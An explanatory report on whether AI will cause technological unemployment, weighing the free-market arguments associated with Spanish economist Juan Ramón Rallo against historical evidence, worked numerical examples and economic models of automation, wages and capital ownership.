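# Juan Ramón Rallo's arguments against fears of AI-driven technological unemployment

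## Rallo and the fear that machines will end work

Juan Ramón Rallo is a Spanish economist, university professor and writer who defends economic liberalism, the view that the state should leave markets largely alone. TheTVDB's *Juan Ramón Rallo*, an entry in a television database, links him particularly with the Austrian school, a tradition that began in Vienna in the 1870s and explains prices and production by individuals' choices. The entry lists three editions of laSexta noche, a Saturday-night debate programme, from April and May 2021. His own show, *Podcast de Juan Ramón Rallo*, is close to a daily commentary on the news. It covers economics, philosophy, politics and liberalism, and had reached episode 1,935 by mid-December 2025. That month's episodes discussed Javier Milei's reforms in Argentina, the fall of Bitcoin, the Spanish left's campaign against tourist flats and what Marx meant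 by alienation.

Free-market economists have a standard reply to the fear that AI will leave people without work: machines move labour to other tasks and do not abolish the need for it. The search for this report found no column, book or recording in which Rallo himself makes that argument about robots or AI. He may well have made it, since the search did not reach his newspaper columns or his book against basic income, and his website would not open. The arguments that follow are therefore attributed to the people who make them, and what Rallo would concede or deny remains unknown.

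### Technological unemployment and the Luddites

Technological unemployment is lasting joblessness caused by machines replacing workers faster than other work appears. John Maynard Keynes made the term famous in a 1930 essay, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, which treated the problem as a temporary phase of adjustment. The definition is stricter than everyday usage, since it excludes a typist who loses a job to a word processor and finds another six months later. Layoff counts therefore cannot settle the dispute, because they do not show whether people found other work.

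English workers who called themselves Luddites, after a mythical leader named Ned Ludd, began smashing stocking frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811. Cloth finishers in Yorkshire and weavers in Lancashire soon attacked machines and mills too. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital offence in 1812, and soldiers and hangings largely suppressed the movement, though attacks recurred until 1816.

Economists later gave the name "Luddite fallacy" to the alleged mistake of inferring from jobs lost to a machine that total employment must fall. The name is a little unfair. The historian Eric Hobsbawm described machine-breaking as a form of bargaining with employers by people who had few other ways to defend their pay. A stocking knitter could be right that a new way of working would ruin the trade without having any opinion about employment in England as a whole. Even writers who think fear of technology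 is overdone tend to grant that workers could be right about their own trades. Lampadia's *Los miedos infundados por las nuevas tecnologías* ("the unfounded fears about new technologies") places the Luddites in a series of alarms that includes the backlash against cars in the 1920s and the worry about overpopulation in the 1970s, but it accepts that the critics of industrialisation had good reason to worry about displacement.

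### Where the inference goes wrong

The step from lost jobs to lower total employment needs an extra premise, which economists call the lump of labour: the assumption that an economy has a fixed amount of work to be done. A little arithmetic shows what the premise does. The number of jobs in an economy equals

jobs = output ÷ (output per hour × hours per worker).

In an economy of 100 people who each work 40 hours a week and make one unit of goods an hour, weekly output is 4,000 units. Suppose a machine doubles output per hour. If output stays at 4,000 units, the economy needs only 2,000 hours of work, enough for 50 full-time jobs. If people buy 8,000 units, all 100 keep their jobs at the old hours. If output stays at 4,000 units but everyone works 20 hours, all 100 also keep their jobs. Jobs disappear only if output grows by less than output per hour and shorter working weeks do not make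 up the difference. The lump of labour idea rests on the extreme case in which output does not grow at all, but the machine itself does not prevent output from growing.

The accusation of fallacy is therefore sound, but an invalid argument can still have a true conclusion. Output might rise too little, or too late, to keep everyone at work. In the example, output of 6,000 units would leave 25 people without a job, even if we don't assume a fixed lump of labour.

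David Ricardo, who supported free markets, argued that machinery can make workers redundant even if the amount of work isn't fixed. He had believed that machinery benefits every class, but changed his mind in the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy* in 1821. In his example, a capitalist has £13,000 a year to support workers and sets half of them to building a machine, so they produce no food or other necessities that year. At the end of the year the capitalist's total wealth is the same, but more of it is in machinery and only £5,500 is left to support labour, so some workers become redundant. Ricardo thought real cases would be milder, since machines usually arrive gradually and owners often pay for them out of new savings. His example shows that there are better arguments for technological unemployment than the one called the "Luddite fallacy".

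### Some jobs vanish

People who say that AI will take our jobs may mean several things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. The weakest version is that particular jobs will disappear. Gonzalo Bernardos, an economist who appeared with Rallo on laSexta noche in May 2021, makes this claim. Montoya (2026) reports in *Gonzalo Bernardos, economista, advierte sobre la IA* that he thinks jobs built on repetitive tasks will not last long, and that people doing repetitive administrative work can start looking for another job. He also advises people to keep training. That advice makes sense only if there is other work to train for, so his warning is compatible with what the optimists believe about total employment.

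An economist who holds that labour moves from one job to another has no reason to dispute that machines eliminate particular jobs, and some reason to insist on it, since workers must leave old jobs to move to new ones. The loss can still be serious for the person concerned. A 55-year-old clerk may never again earn what the old post paid, even if the total number of jobs rises.

### Total employment falls

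The stronger version of the fear, and the one the charge of fallacy is aimed at, is that the economy as a whole will have fewer jobs. Enrique Dans, who teaches innovation at IE University in Madrid, states it unusually plainly in *La aritmética del trabajo* (2023). He argues that a firm that refuses to adopt the new algorithms will end up with worse or more expensive products than its rivals, so firms have to adopt them. Once a firm can do more with less, it will either employ fewer people or ask the same people to do more, which displaces whoever did that work before. Dans considers it certain that technology will create unemployment, and he calls it naive to expect jobs in developing the technology to make up the loss.

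The first steps are persuasive. Competition does push firms to adopt what their rivals adopt, and a firm with the same sales and better machines needs fewer people. But the conclusion may not hold for the whole economy, because sales may change, in that firm or in others. Dans is probably right that building AI will not employ as many people as AI displaces, but few economists base their case on those jobs. They base it on what customers and owners do with the money that cheaper production saves them, which can create work in trades unrelated to software. Dans's argument about the employer does not address that possibility, so it does not justify "certainty".

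Other pessimists make a stronger argument. Data Noticias cites Martin Ford, an American writer on automation, and Daniel Susskind, a British economist, for the view that technologies such as AI will create very few new jobs, leading to more poverty and technological unemployment. This is a prediction about how much new work will appear and whether people or machines will do it. It does not depend on the lump of labour assumption, and calling it a Luddite fallacy does not answer it. Answering it requires evidence that people will get the new work.

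Daniel Lacalle, another Spanish free-market economist, bases his optimism on the failure of past predictions. In *Robots do not destroy employment, politicians do*, he tells students that if the fifty-year forecasts of the past had been right, the world would have run out of water, oil and jobs seventeen years ago. He also suspects a political motive for spreading fear, since frightened citizens are more willing to submit to politicians, who he says cannot protect them from robots anyway. The failed forecasts are a fair reason to discount confident predictions of mass joblessness, but a weaker reason to believe the opposite prediction. The suspected motive has no bearing on whether the predictions are true, because politicians can also exploit a real danger.

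El Cronista's *Los robots nos van a dejar sin trabajo* ("robots are going to leave us without work") is more direct. It lists the idea that robots compete with human labour and therefore destroy employment as the first of five myths, and cites the number of jobs in the United States as evidence against it. That is the right kind of evidence for a claim about total employment, but the share of adults with a job is a better test, because the American population has also grown and a country can add jobs while that share falls.

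Recent hiring figures have a similar problem. Toni Roldán, who directs the economic policy centre at the Spanish business school Esade, thinks mass job destruction is unlikely and says that every technological revolution has created many jobs. In a September radio interview, Onda Cero's *Toni Roldán señala los primeros efectos que la IA está teniendo* (2026), he adds that American firms are hiring more than ever. High hiring is evidence against the idea that employers have already stopped needing people, but hiring also rises when workers change jobs more often, so it has to be compared with the number who leave or lose their jobs.

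The fear of automation may persist whatever the figures show, because job losses are easier to imagine than new jobs. The designer Luis Anslow runs Pessimists Archive, which collects old alarms about new technology, and he traces this fear back more than a century. Delgado (2026), in *Luis Anslow, diseñador de software*, reports his view that it is easier to picture one person losing a job to AI than many people in jobs that nobody has invented yet. This seems right, and it is a good reason not to treat the lack of a list of future jobs as proof that there will be none. But it doesn't show that the jobs will come, and optimists, who can't picture them either, have to argue from past experience. The economist Juan Iranzo (2026) does so in *La IA no nos aniquilará, pero puede arruinarnos*, where he observes that new technologies have generally brought large benefits after an initial period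 of fear and rejection.

### Wages fall

Even if everyone kept a job, machines could reduce many people's real wages, meaning what their pay can buy. Whether displaced workers end up unemployed or paid less depends partly on how freely wages can move. Where wages can fall, these workers may find other jobs by accepting lower pay. A minimum wage or collective agreement can prevent this, leaving some of them unemployed.

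Defenders of the free market often say that labour markets will find a place for everyone if governments do not interfere, and Lacalle blames politicians for lost employment in his title. Even if this view is correct, it answers only the claim that total employment must fall, and leaves open how much the jobs will pay. An economist who argues that wages will adjust to prevent technological unemployment has not yet addressed the concerns of workers whose wages would fall.

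Juan Torres López (2017), an economist at the University of Seville and a critic of free-market policy, distinguishes the questions more carefully than most. He accepts that automation and robots will eliminate many tasks and jobs, but argues that the total number of jobs will fall only if working hours do not come down and governments keep their present economic policies. In his view, those policies create artificial scarcity, reduce wages and raise the profits of large companies and banks. In terms of the arithmetic above, he wants to reduce hours per worker and to raise output by giving more people the means to buy it.

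Economists often accuse those who would share out work through shorter hours of assuming a "lump of labour", or a fixed amount of work. The charge would only partly fit Torres López, because he thinks policy is holding down purchasing power and need not, so he does not take the amount of work as given. Torres López, who is on the left, and a free-market economist like Lacalle disagree about which policies destroy jobs, but they agree that machines do not inevitably destroy them by themselves.

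Another worry is that AI could make jobs worse even if it does not cause mass job losses. In *La crisis laboral por la IA de la que nadie habla*, García Villarejo (2026) attributes this warning to the columnist Parmy Olson. Employment totals would not show such a change, and wage figures might not either.

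## Why displaced workers have found other work

The standard free-market account of where displaced workers go, which may differ from Rallo's own, is two centuries old. Jean-Baptiste Say, a French economist of the early nineteenth century, is one of four writers whom Roldán Báez (2022) compares on machinery and employment in *Impulso tecnológico y transformación económica*. Say pointed to the printing press, which put copyists out of work but made books so cheap that printing soon employed far more people than copying ever had. An article in El Cronista prompted by ChatGPT describes the same process, in which lower costs lead to lower prices, which expand markets and so increase hiring.

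Printing is a favourable case for this explanation because the new jobs appeared in the trade that adopted the machine. Often they don't, and the explanation then depends on how customers use the money they save.

### The mechanism in numbers

Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 shirts that sell for €10 each. If cloth and machines cost nothing, the workers share the full €10,000 and earn €100 each. A machine then halves the labour needed for each shirt, and competition lowers the price to €5.

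If buyers take 2,000 shirts at the new price, they still spend €10,000 and all 100 workers keep their jobs. If they still want only 1,000 shirts, the trade needs 50 workers and the other 50 lose their jobs. But the buyers now have €5,000 that they used to spend on shirts. If they spend it on restaurant meals, and restaurants also pay €100 per worker, the restaurants can employ 50 more people. Total employment is 100 in both cases, and in the second case people also get meals that they couldn't afford before.

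The price elasticity of demand, meaning how strongly the quantity bought responds to price, determines which case applies. With a constant elasticity *e*, halving the price multiplies the quantity bought by 2^*e*, so the shirt trade employs 50 × 2^*e* people.

| Elasticity | Shirts sold | Shirt workers | Change in jobs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50 | +50 |
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 71 | +29 |
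| 1 | 2,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | 141 | −41 |

At an elasticity above 1, the machine increases employment in its own trade, and other trades lose customers to that trade. Total employment stays the same only because the example assumes that people keep spending the same amount and that all of it pays for labour at €100 per worker, and either assumption can be wrong.

Marx, whom Roldán Báez also discusses, attacked the first, objecting in *Capital* that workers who lose their wages also stop being customers. The 50 who left the shirt trade used to spend €5,000 a year on other things. If they stop, the loss cancels the €5,000 that shirt buyers now spend elsewhere, and the restaurants have no extra sales to hire for. Torres López's complaint about purchasing power is a modern version of this worry. He adds that policies that reduce purchasing power are one of the main obstacles to automation,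 because customers must be able to afford what robots make.

The usual reply is that something makes up for the lost spending until the 50 workers find jobs. They may live on savings or unemployment benefit, the central bank may cut interest rates, or wages and prices may fall until the same money buys more labour. Once the restaurants hire them, their wages support the higher level of output. This reply is reasonable in normal times but weak in a slump, when employers are cutting jobs everywhere and spending may not recover for years.

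The second assumption matters more when automation spreads across many trades at once. Suppose machines already do 80% of the work in restaurants. Of the €5,000 that buyers spend there, only €1,000 pays for labour. That employs 10 people at €100 each, and could employ all 50 displaced workers only if they accepted €20 each. The other €4,000 goes to the owners of the machines, and whether it employs anyone depends on what they buy. If people spend what they save, businesses will make new sales, but this creates many jobs at the old wage only if the things people buy still need a lot of human work.

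### Food, cloth and bank counters

Farming is the largest test so far, and demand for food is inelastic, since people eat only so much however cheap it gets. Farms employed about 41% of American workers in 1900 and about 2% in 2000, yet the number of Americans in work rose from under 30 million to about 137 million. The share of adults with a job also rose, from about 57% in 1948 to 64% in 2000, largely because more women took paid work. This could not have happened if the amount of work were fixed.

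New demand absorbed most of the labour that farms no longer needed, but people also chose to work less. The American factory work week fell from nearly 60 hours in 1900 to about 40 after the Second World War. Over the twentieth century, children left the labour force and older people retired earlier.

Spain made the same move out of farming later and faster, with the share of workers on farms falling from roughly 40% in 1960 to about 4% today. The move went less smoothly there, and unemployment rose from below 5% in the mid-1970s to above 20% a decade later. Economists mostly blame oil prices, wage setting and rigid contracts, and few blame farm machinery. Still, people who left farming in those years found that the number of jobs elsewhere had stopped growing, for which free-market economists would blame bad policy.

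The economist James Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, reports that nineteenth-century machines removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs in the United States quadrupled between 1830 and 1900. Cloth had been so expensive that many people owned very few clothes, and when its price fell they bought much more.

That growth did not last. In *Automation and Jobs* (2019), Bessen compared cotton textiles, steel and cars over long periods. In each industry, employment rose with productivity for decades, then fell as productivity kept rising. Bessen argues that demand becomes less elastic as people's wants are met. Once people own plenty of shirts, for example, they buy few more when the price falls. An industry can therefore gain jobs from one machine and lose them to the next, so its past is a poor guide to which will happen.

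The history of bank tellers can support either optimism or pessimism about automation, depending on the period considered. American banks installed cash machines in large numbers in the 1990s, and Bessen found that the average city branch went from 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Because branches were cheaper to run, banks opened 43% more of them in urban areas, and the total number of tellers held up. Since about 2010 that number has dropped steeply as customers have moved their banking to phones.

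Accountants also feared for their jobs when the spreadsheet arrived in the early 1980s, as Andrés (2026) recalls in *La gran paradoja de la IA es que creará más empleo*. In 2015, the American radio programme *Planet Money* counted about 400,000 fewer bookkeeping and accounting clerks than in 1980, but about 600,000 more accountants. Calculations that had taken days became cheap, and clients asked for many more of them. The total number of jobs rose, though a clerk without an accounting qualification couldn't simply take one of the new posts.

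### Work that nobody had a name for

Freed spending also goes to new kinds of work. In *New Frontiers*, David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller (2024) compared successive editions of the US Census Bureau's index of job titles to see when new titles appeared. They found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 were in kinds of job that the index did not contain in 1940.

The figure probably overstates how new the work is. The added titles include wind-turbine technician, which is a new job, but also sommelier, and people were choosing wine for diners long before the Census Bureau added that title. Still, the count shows that forecasters in 1940 could not have listed most of the jobs of 2018.

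Using the text of patents, they also found that new job titles followed inventions that made an occupation's output more useful or valuable. Inventions that took over an occupation's tasks slowed the appearance of new titles and reduced demand for the occupation. So new work did not automatically appear wherever machines destroyed old work. Until 1980 much of the new work was in factory and office jobs with middling pay, and since then it has been mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, badly paid services. A machinist displaced after 1980 was therefore more likely to find the new jobs either out of reach or worse than the old one.

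### Ricardo's objection and sixty years of slow wages

Ricardo's 1821 example challenges the basis of this account. In it, a capitalist moves half the workforce from producing necessities to building a machine. The capitalist's yearly profit stays at £2,000, but the value of everything produced each year falls from £15,000 to £7,500. Owners decide based on profit, but wages come out of total output, so a machine can be worth installing even if it leaves less to pay wages with. Because total output has shrunk, no spending is freed to employ the displaced workers.

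Ricardo did not want governments to discourage machinery, which he thought would drive capital abroad and leave workers even worse off. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell later gave the best-known theoretical reply. He argued that when machines throw people out of work, wages fall until other employers can profitably hire them, so total output rises rather than falling. In the 1980s, Paul Samuelson defended Ricardo with a mathematical model in which output does fall. But even if Wicksell was right, employment recovers in his account because wages fall.

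Something like this seems to have happened in early industrial Britain. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen compared estimates of output and real wages. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% but the real wage rose by only 12%, and most of the gain went to profits. From 1840 to 1900, wages grew faster than output, with the real wage rising by 123% and output per worker by 90%. Allen argues that the new technology needed a great deal of capital, which was scarce at first. High profits paid for more of it, and wages rose once capital had become plentiful.

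Optimists have two fair answers. Britain's population grew very fast in those years, and the country fought Napoleon and then taxed imported grain, so machines were not the only cause of poor wages. Other historians also read the evidence differently. Gregory Clark's wage series, for example, shows faster growth in the same period. Even with these answers, someone who started work in 1790 could have spent a whole working life waiting for the wage growth that the optimists correctly predict.

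### New tasks and industrial robots

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo state the modern objection most precisely. *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) treats production as a list of tasks, each done by people or by machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which they call the displacement effect. It also lowers costs, and the extra output requires people for the remaining tasks, as in the shirt example. Labour recovers its share of income only if new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

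A machine that saves little money leaves customers with little extra to spend elsewhere. The shirt example left out the cost of the machine. If the machine replaces 50 workers but costs €4,800 to run, the price of a shirt falls only to €9.80. Buyers who still want 1,000 shirts then have €200 left to spend elsewhere, enough for two jobs. The other €4,800 goes to the machine's owners and suppliers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so" technologies and worry about them more than about highly productive ones, because a highly productive machine at least makes its customers much richer.

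They also estimated that in the United States, displacement reduced the demand for labour by about 0.48% a year from 1947 to 1987, while new tasks raised it by about 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, displacement reduced demand by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. The two economists inferred these rates from changes in labour's share of income within industries rather than observing tasks directly, and that share can also fall because a few large firms come to dominate a market or because companies move work abroad. American unemployment was low in 2017, so if the estimates are right, the thirty-year imbalance mainly affected what people earned.

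*Robots and Jobs* (2020) does find that industrial robots reduced employment. It compares American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007, some of which depended heavily on industries that were adopting robots, such as carmaking. It estimates that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. That comes to roughly 400,000 lost jobs over the period, which is a small share of the American workforce but a large loss for the places concerned.

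A comparison between places tends to miss gains that spread across the country. If robots in Michigan make cars cheaper, a driver in Arizona may spend the difference at a local dentist. Acemoglu and Restrepo allow for trade between areas in their national estimates, but those estimates then depend on their model. Evidence from other countries is also more favorable to robots. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that robots eliminated many manufacturing jobs in Germany but that new service jobs offset the loss. In *Robots and Firms* (2021), Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that bought robots increased their workforce by about 10% on average, which is nearly the opposite of what Dans expects, while competition destroyed jobs at rivals that had not bought them.

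The broadest survey, mentioned by El Cronista, is a review of more than 100 studies from four decades, led by the economist Kerstin Hötte. It also supports the optimists, concluding that technology created or restored more jobs than it displaced, although low-skilled and manufacturing workers lost out. Because the studies cover very different firms, industries and regions, the review is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

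### Who finds the other work

National totals do not show whether the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2024) checked this for telephone operators in *Answering the Call of Automation*. Telephone operator had been one of the most common jobs for young American women, but between 1920 and 1940 AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in over half of the American network, city by city. Feigenbaum and Gross found that young women who came of age after the change were as likely to work as earlier young women had been, because offices and restaurants were hiring. But ten years later, the operators themselves were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be in lower-paid work or to have left work altogether.

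Britain's handloom weavers had a longer decline. Standard estimates put the number of cotton handloom weavers at about 240,000 in the 1820s and little more than 40,000 by 1850. Many stayed at the loom while their pay collapsed, and their children went into the factories. Labour moved to other work in both groups, but often because new workers took different jobs, rather than because displaced workers changed theirs.

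Two centuries of labour-saving machines have not left industrial countries with a lasting shortage of work. Real wages eventually rose enormously, though in Britain the rise may have been delayed by two generations. Displaced workers fared much worse, and some had still not recovered after ten years. The historical evidence also comes from few cases. Pijoan-Mas, in *Cambio Tecnológico y el Futuro del Empleo*, counts three great technological revolutions since 1750, and in all three people remained better than machines at many of the things customers wanted next.

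## Whether people could earn a wage if AI did everything better

Some economists argue that people could still earn a wage even if machines became better than them at every kind of work. They usually appeal to comparative advantage, an idea that David Ricardo published in 1817, four years before he changed his mind about machinery. Whether Rallo uses it against fears of AI is unknown, so the version given here is that of Noah Smith, an American economics writer. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), Smith accepts that AI may one day outdo people at every conceivable task. He still thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the vast majority of people will have well-paid jobs, many of them similar to the jobs of 2024. Many readers took this as a promise, and when Smith reposted the article two years later, he stressed that he had only called it possible.

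Econlib, an economics website, explains the idea with a master weaver and an apprentice. The master does everything twice as fast but leaves the winding of bobbins to the apprentice, because winding would take time away from the loom. The master has an absolute advantage in both jobs, which means producing more per hour. The apprentice has a comparative advantage in winding, which means doing it at a lower opportunity cost. The opportunity cost of an hour's winding is what that hour would have produced in its best alternative use, and an hour of the apprentice's time would have produced little cloth.

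For dividing the work by task to help, the master has to be further ahead at the loom than at the bobbins. If the master were exactly twice as fast at both, winding a bobbin would mean giving up the same amount of cloth whoever did it, so the division would gain nothing. The apprentice would still have a job, though, because the master has only so many hours. Much of the case for human employment under AI depends on that shortage of hours.

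### Reports and translations

Suppose a machine and a person can both write reports and translate documents, and the machine is far better at each.

| | Reports per hour | Translations per hour | Opportunity cost of one translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 60 | 12 | 5 reports |
| Person | 2 | 1 | 2 reports |

The machine is 30 times as fast as the person at reports but only 12 times as fast at translations, so the person has a comparative advantage in translating. If one machine-hour moves from translations to reports, the economy gains 60 reports and loses 12 translations. Moving 12 human hours from reports to translations restores the 12 translations and loses 24 reports. The economy ends up with 36 more reports and the same number of translations.

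Both sides can share the gain. If one translation trades for three reports, the people who made 12 translations get 36 reports, when they could have written only 24 in the same time. The machine's owner gives up 36 reports for translations that would have taken the machine as long as writing 60. Any rate between two and five reports per translation leaves both sides better off.

A bigger lead for the machine doesn't change this. If it were a thousand times faster at both tasks, it would still give up five reports for each translation, and each human hour moved to translating would still add three reports to the total. Some optimists therefore treat the matter as settled. *AI Job Loss and the Limits of Comparative Advantage* attributes to the essayist David Oks the view that comparative advantage is a mathematical theorem and proves that AI cannot cause mass unemployment. The theorem is about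 how much two producers can make between them, and it doesn't determine how much the person will earn.

### How the price of machine time limits wages

Suppose an hour of machine time costs €120. A machine translation then costs €10 and a machine report €2. A person who translates one document an hour cannot earn more than €10 an hour, because customers would otherwise use the machine. The same person could write two reports an hour and sell them for €4 in total, so the hourly wage will be between €4 and €10. It will be close to €10 if customers want so many translations that machines still have to do some of them.

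Now suppose the price of machine time falls to €12 an hour. A machine translation then costs €1, and a person can earn at most €1 an hour by translating. An hour's wage still buys one translation, but it buys less food if land and energy keep the price of a basket at €12. The worker would need 12 hours to earn a basket, up from 1.2. A household that eats ten baskets a week would need 120 hours of work to buy them, up from 12.

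*Comparative advantage of humans and AI* illustrates the same difficulty with a house painter. The painter has a comparative advantage over a lawyer in painting houses, but if robot painters cost $1 an hour, the lawyer would hire the painter only if the painter did the job for less than the robots. Textbook examples with two producers leave out this competition from a third producer.

Spain's minimum wage is above €9 an hour, so an employer there could legally hire the translator at €10 but not at €1. Abolishing the minimum wage would create jobs that pay only €1 an hour, and many people with savings or family support would refuse them.

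*Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a reply to Oks, makes the general point that Oks can be right about comparative advantage and still be wrong to tell ordinary people not to worry, because a labour market can keep people employed while their pay falls and the owners of capital take the surplus. The essay also warns of "pipeline collapse", in which firms stop hiring juniors because machines do junior work more cheaply, and nobody gets the experience needed for senior posts. The reports-and-translations example cannot show this because it assumes people's skills are fixed.

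### What would have to stay scarce

Smith responds to the concern about falling wages by arguing that machine time may not become cheap. AI runs on computing power, which will always be limited, and a chip that is translating cannot design a drug at the same time. As AI improves, its best uses become more valuable, which raises the opportunity cost of using it for anything else. If an hour of machine time rose from €120 to €1,200, the ceiling on the translator's wage would rise from €10 to €100. On this view, improvements in AI can make people richer even when they do work that AI does better.

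This argument is strong for as long as the shortage of computing power lasts. In Ricardo's own example, England traded cloth for Portuguese wine even though Portugal needed fewer workers to make either. Portugal could not produce more workers to end its shortage, but a firm that is short of machine time can order more chips. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) expect that computing power may earn very high returns at first, then no more than any other capital once enough of it exists, although they add that the adjustment could take a long time. Smith's argument requires uses for computing power to grow at least as fast as the supply, and economic theory doesn't establish that they will.

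The costs of employing someone, apart from the wage, must also be low. Suppose a desk, insurance and payroll cost an employer €3 an hour. If a machine does an hour of a translator's work for €10, the employer can pay the translator up to €7. If the machine does it for €1, the employer loses €2 an hour even if the translator works for nothing.

Checking a person's work can also use up the gain from hiring them. The machine translates a document in five minutes. If it takes two minutes to check a person's translation, hiring the person saves only three minutes of machine time, worth €6 at €120 an hour. If it takes more than five minutes, hiring the person wastes machine time, and the loss grows as the price of machine time rises.

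The last condition concerns what people need to live. A shortage of chips limits only machines, but machines and people both need energy and land. If a data centre can earn more from a megawatt-hour than a bakery can, it will outbid the bakery, and bread will become more expensive. Smith recognises this danger and suggests that governments could limit how much energy AI uses. This is a sensible precaution, but it means his optimistic case may need a state willing to intervene in the market, which a free-market economist might not want to rely on.

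### What happened to the horses

None of the three conditions held for horses. According to Lampadia, the economist Wassily Leontief asked in 1983 whether machines would replace workers as they had replaced horses. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee returned to the question in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015). The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, despite the railway and the telegraph. By 1960 only about three million were left, a decline that no one in 1900 would have predicted from the previous sixty years.

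Comparative advantage did not keep horses in work. The economic historian Gregory Clark points out in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that every horse could always have been kept at work at some wage, but that wage would not have covered its feed. In 1950 a horse could still pull a cart, which would have freed a lorry for other jobs. But horses needed stables, drivers and pasture that had better uses, and firms could buy more lorries.

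One difference between people and horses is that customers may prefer a human doctor, teacher or therapist even if a machine would do the job better. Chess computers have been stronger than any human for two decades, and people still pay to watch humans play. *Comparative advantage of humans and AI* classes this as product differentiation rather than comparative advantage. The distinction matters because the machine's price sets no firm ceiling on the human's wage if customers don't accept the machine as a substitute.

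This preference could support a lot of employment. Suppose wages now make up 60% of national income, and automation reduces that to 20%, all of it earned in services where customers insist on a person. If national income also grows from 100 to 500, total wages rise from 60 to 100. Without that growth, they fall to 20. The calculation assumes that customers will still insist on a person once machines become very good and very cheap, which is hard to know in advance. Some families may always want a human carer, but others may choose a cheaper machine.

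Another reply is that people and machines are complements, meaning each makes the other more productive. The Spanish economist Luis Garicano, in William Blair's *The Work AI Cannot Reach*, argues that AI is more likely to reshape jobs than to replace them, because the most valuable work combines thinking with relationships and physical tasks. For example, a building inspector who spends one hour on site and four hours writing up each visit completes eight inspections in a 40-hour week. If AI does the writing, the same inspector can complete 40, and may earn much more if customers want that many.

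Garicano's argument is convincing for jobs that AI can do only in part, but it doesn't apply once a robot can also visit the site. Horses were complements to railways, which increased the demand for them in the nineteenth century because goods had to get to and from the station. Lorries later took over that part of the journey.

Complementarity may also help some workers and hurt others. Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, whose research appears in IESE's *Cómo entender el impacto potencial de la IA en el trabajo* (2024), say the future of employment may depend on AI's autonomy and the amount of computing power. In their model, AI that can work unsupervised mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, who can leave routine problems to it, while AI that can only assist a human mainly benefits the least knowledgeable, who can now solve problems they couldn't before.

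### Wages in two models of full automation

The two best-known models of this future both concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the work people can. Korinek and Suh divide work into small tasks and rank them by complexity. Machines take over the simplest tasks first and then move up the ranking, while savings pay for more machines. Until machines can do even the most complex tasks, the extra machines raise the value of the tasks that only people can do. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation takes over those tasks and how fast investment makes the remaining ones more valuable.

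The result depends on how many very complex tasks there are. Wages can rise for ever if complexity has no upper limit and enough hard tasks always remain. If complexity has a limit, machines reach it in finite time and wages collapse, however much people save. In the simulations, wages collapse as the economy approaches full automation, when too many workers are competing for too few tasks.

Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within five. They took those timelines from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI might arrive in 5 to 20 years. The model is therefore not independent evidence about timing, and nobody knows whether the complexity of human work has a limit. The model does show that wages can rise during most of the transition and still collapse at the end.

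Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) assumes that computers can already do all economically valuable work and that computing power keeps growing. He separates "bottleneck" work, without which growth would stall, from "supplementary" work, such as some hospitality and art, without which growth could continue. In his model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may continue to do some of it alongside them. People alone may continue to do some supplementary work because computing power is more useful elsewhere. Fortune's *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs* (2026) gives a similar reason, that most jobs would not be worth automating.

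In Restrepo's model, wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work. This is the same limit as in the translation example, where a human hour is worth a twelfth of a machine-hour. He also finds that labour's share of national income falls towards zero, but this need not mean that wages collapse. Suppose people work 1,200 hours at €10 an hour and machines run for 100 hours at €120 an hour. Each generates €12,000, so labour's share is half. If the machines' hours rise to 10,000 and the hourly rates don't change, labour's share falls to about 1%, but people still earn €10 an hour.

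In Korinek and Suh's collapse, then, people lose pay that they used to earn because machines could not do their work, whereas in Restrepo's vanishing share they may earn as much as before while nearly all the growth goes to the owners of machines. Korinek and Suh also find that wages fall further if growth is limited by something nobody can produce more of. Land could be such a limit. In the earlier example, scarce land kept the price of food at €12 while the wage fell to €1.

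### Who owns the machines

Brynjolfsson and McAfee observe that people, unlike horses, can own capital. This may be the most important difference. When machine time costs €12 an hour, someone who translates for 40 hours a week earns €40, but someone who rents out a machine for the same hours receives €480 before running costs. A population that owned enough machines could live very well without wages. But most people own little besides a home, and those who spend all their pay each month cannot buy shares in AI companies before that pay falls.

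Rallo devoted a podcast episode in December 2025 to the poverty of young Spaniards. According to its description, they are 75% poorer than young people were twenty years earlier. The description doesn't mention AI, but a generation with so little wealth would be in a bad position if income shifted from wages to capital.

People who expect that shift often propose a basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. In *Contra la renta básica* ("against basic income"), Rallo (2015) asks whether such a payment is just and whether it is efficient for growth and job creation, and he rejects it in the name of liberty. Someone who rejects a basic income but accepts that wages could collapse needs to propose another source of income for people without capital, such as charity or much wider private ownership. No statement by Rallo has come to light on the scarcity of machine time, the cost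 of employing people or competition for land and energy, so it is unknown whether he thinks people could still earn a decent wage.

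## Whether AI breaks the historical pattern

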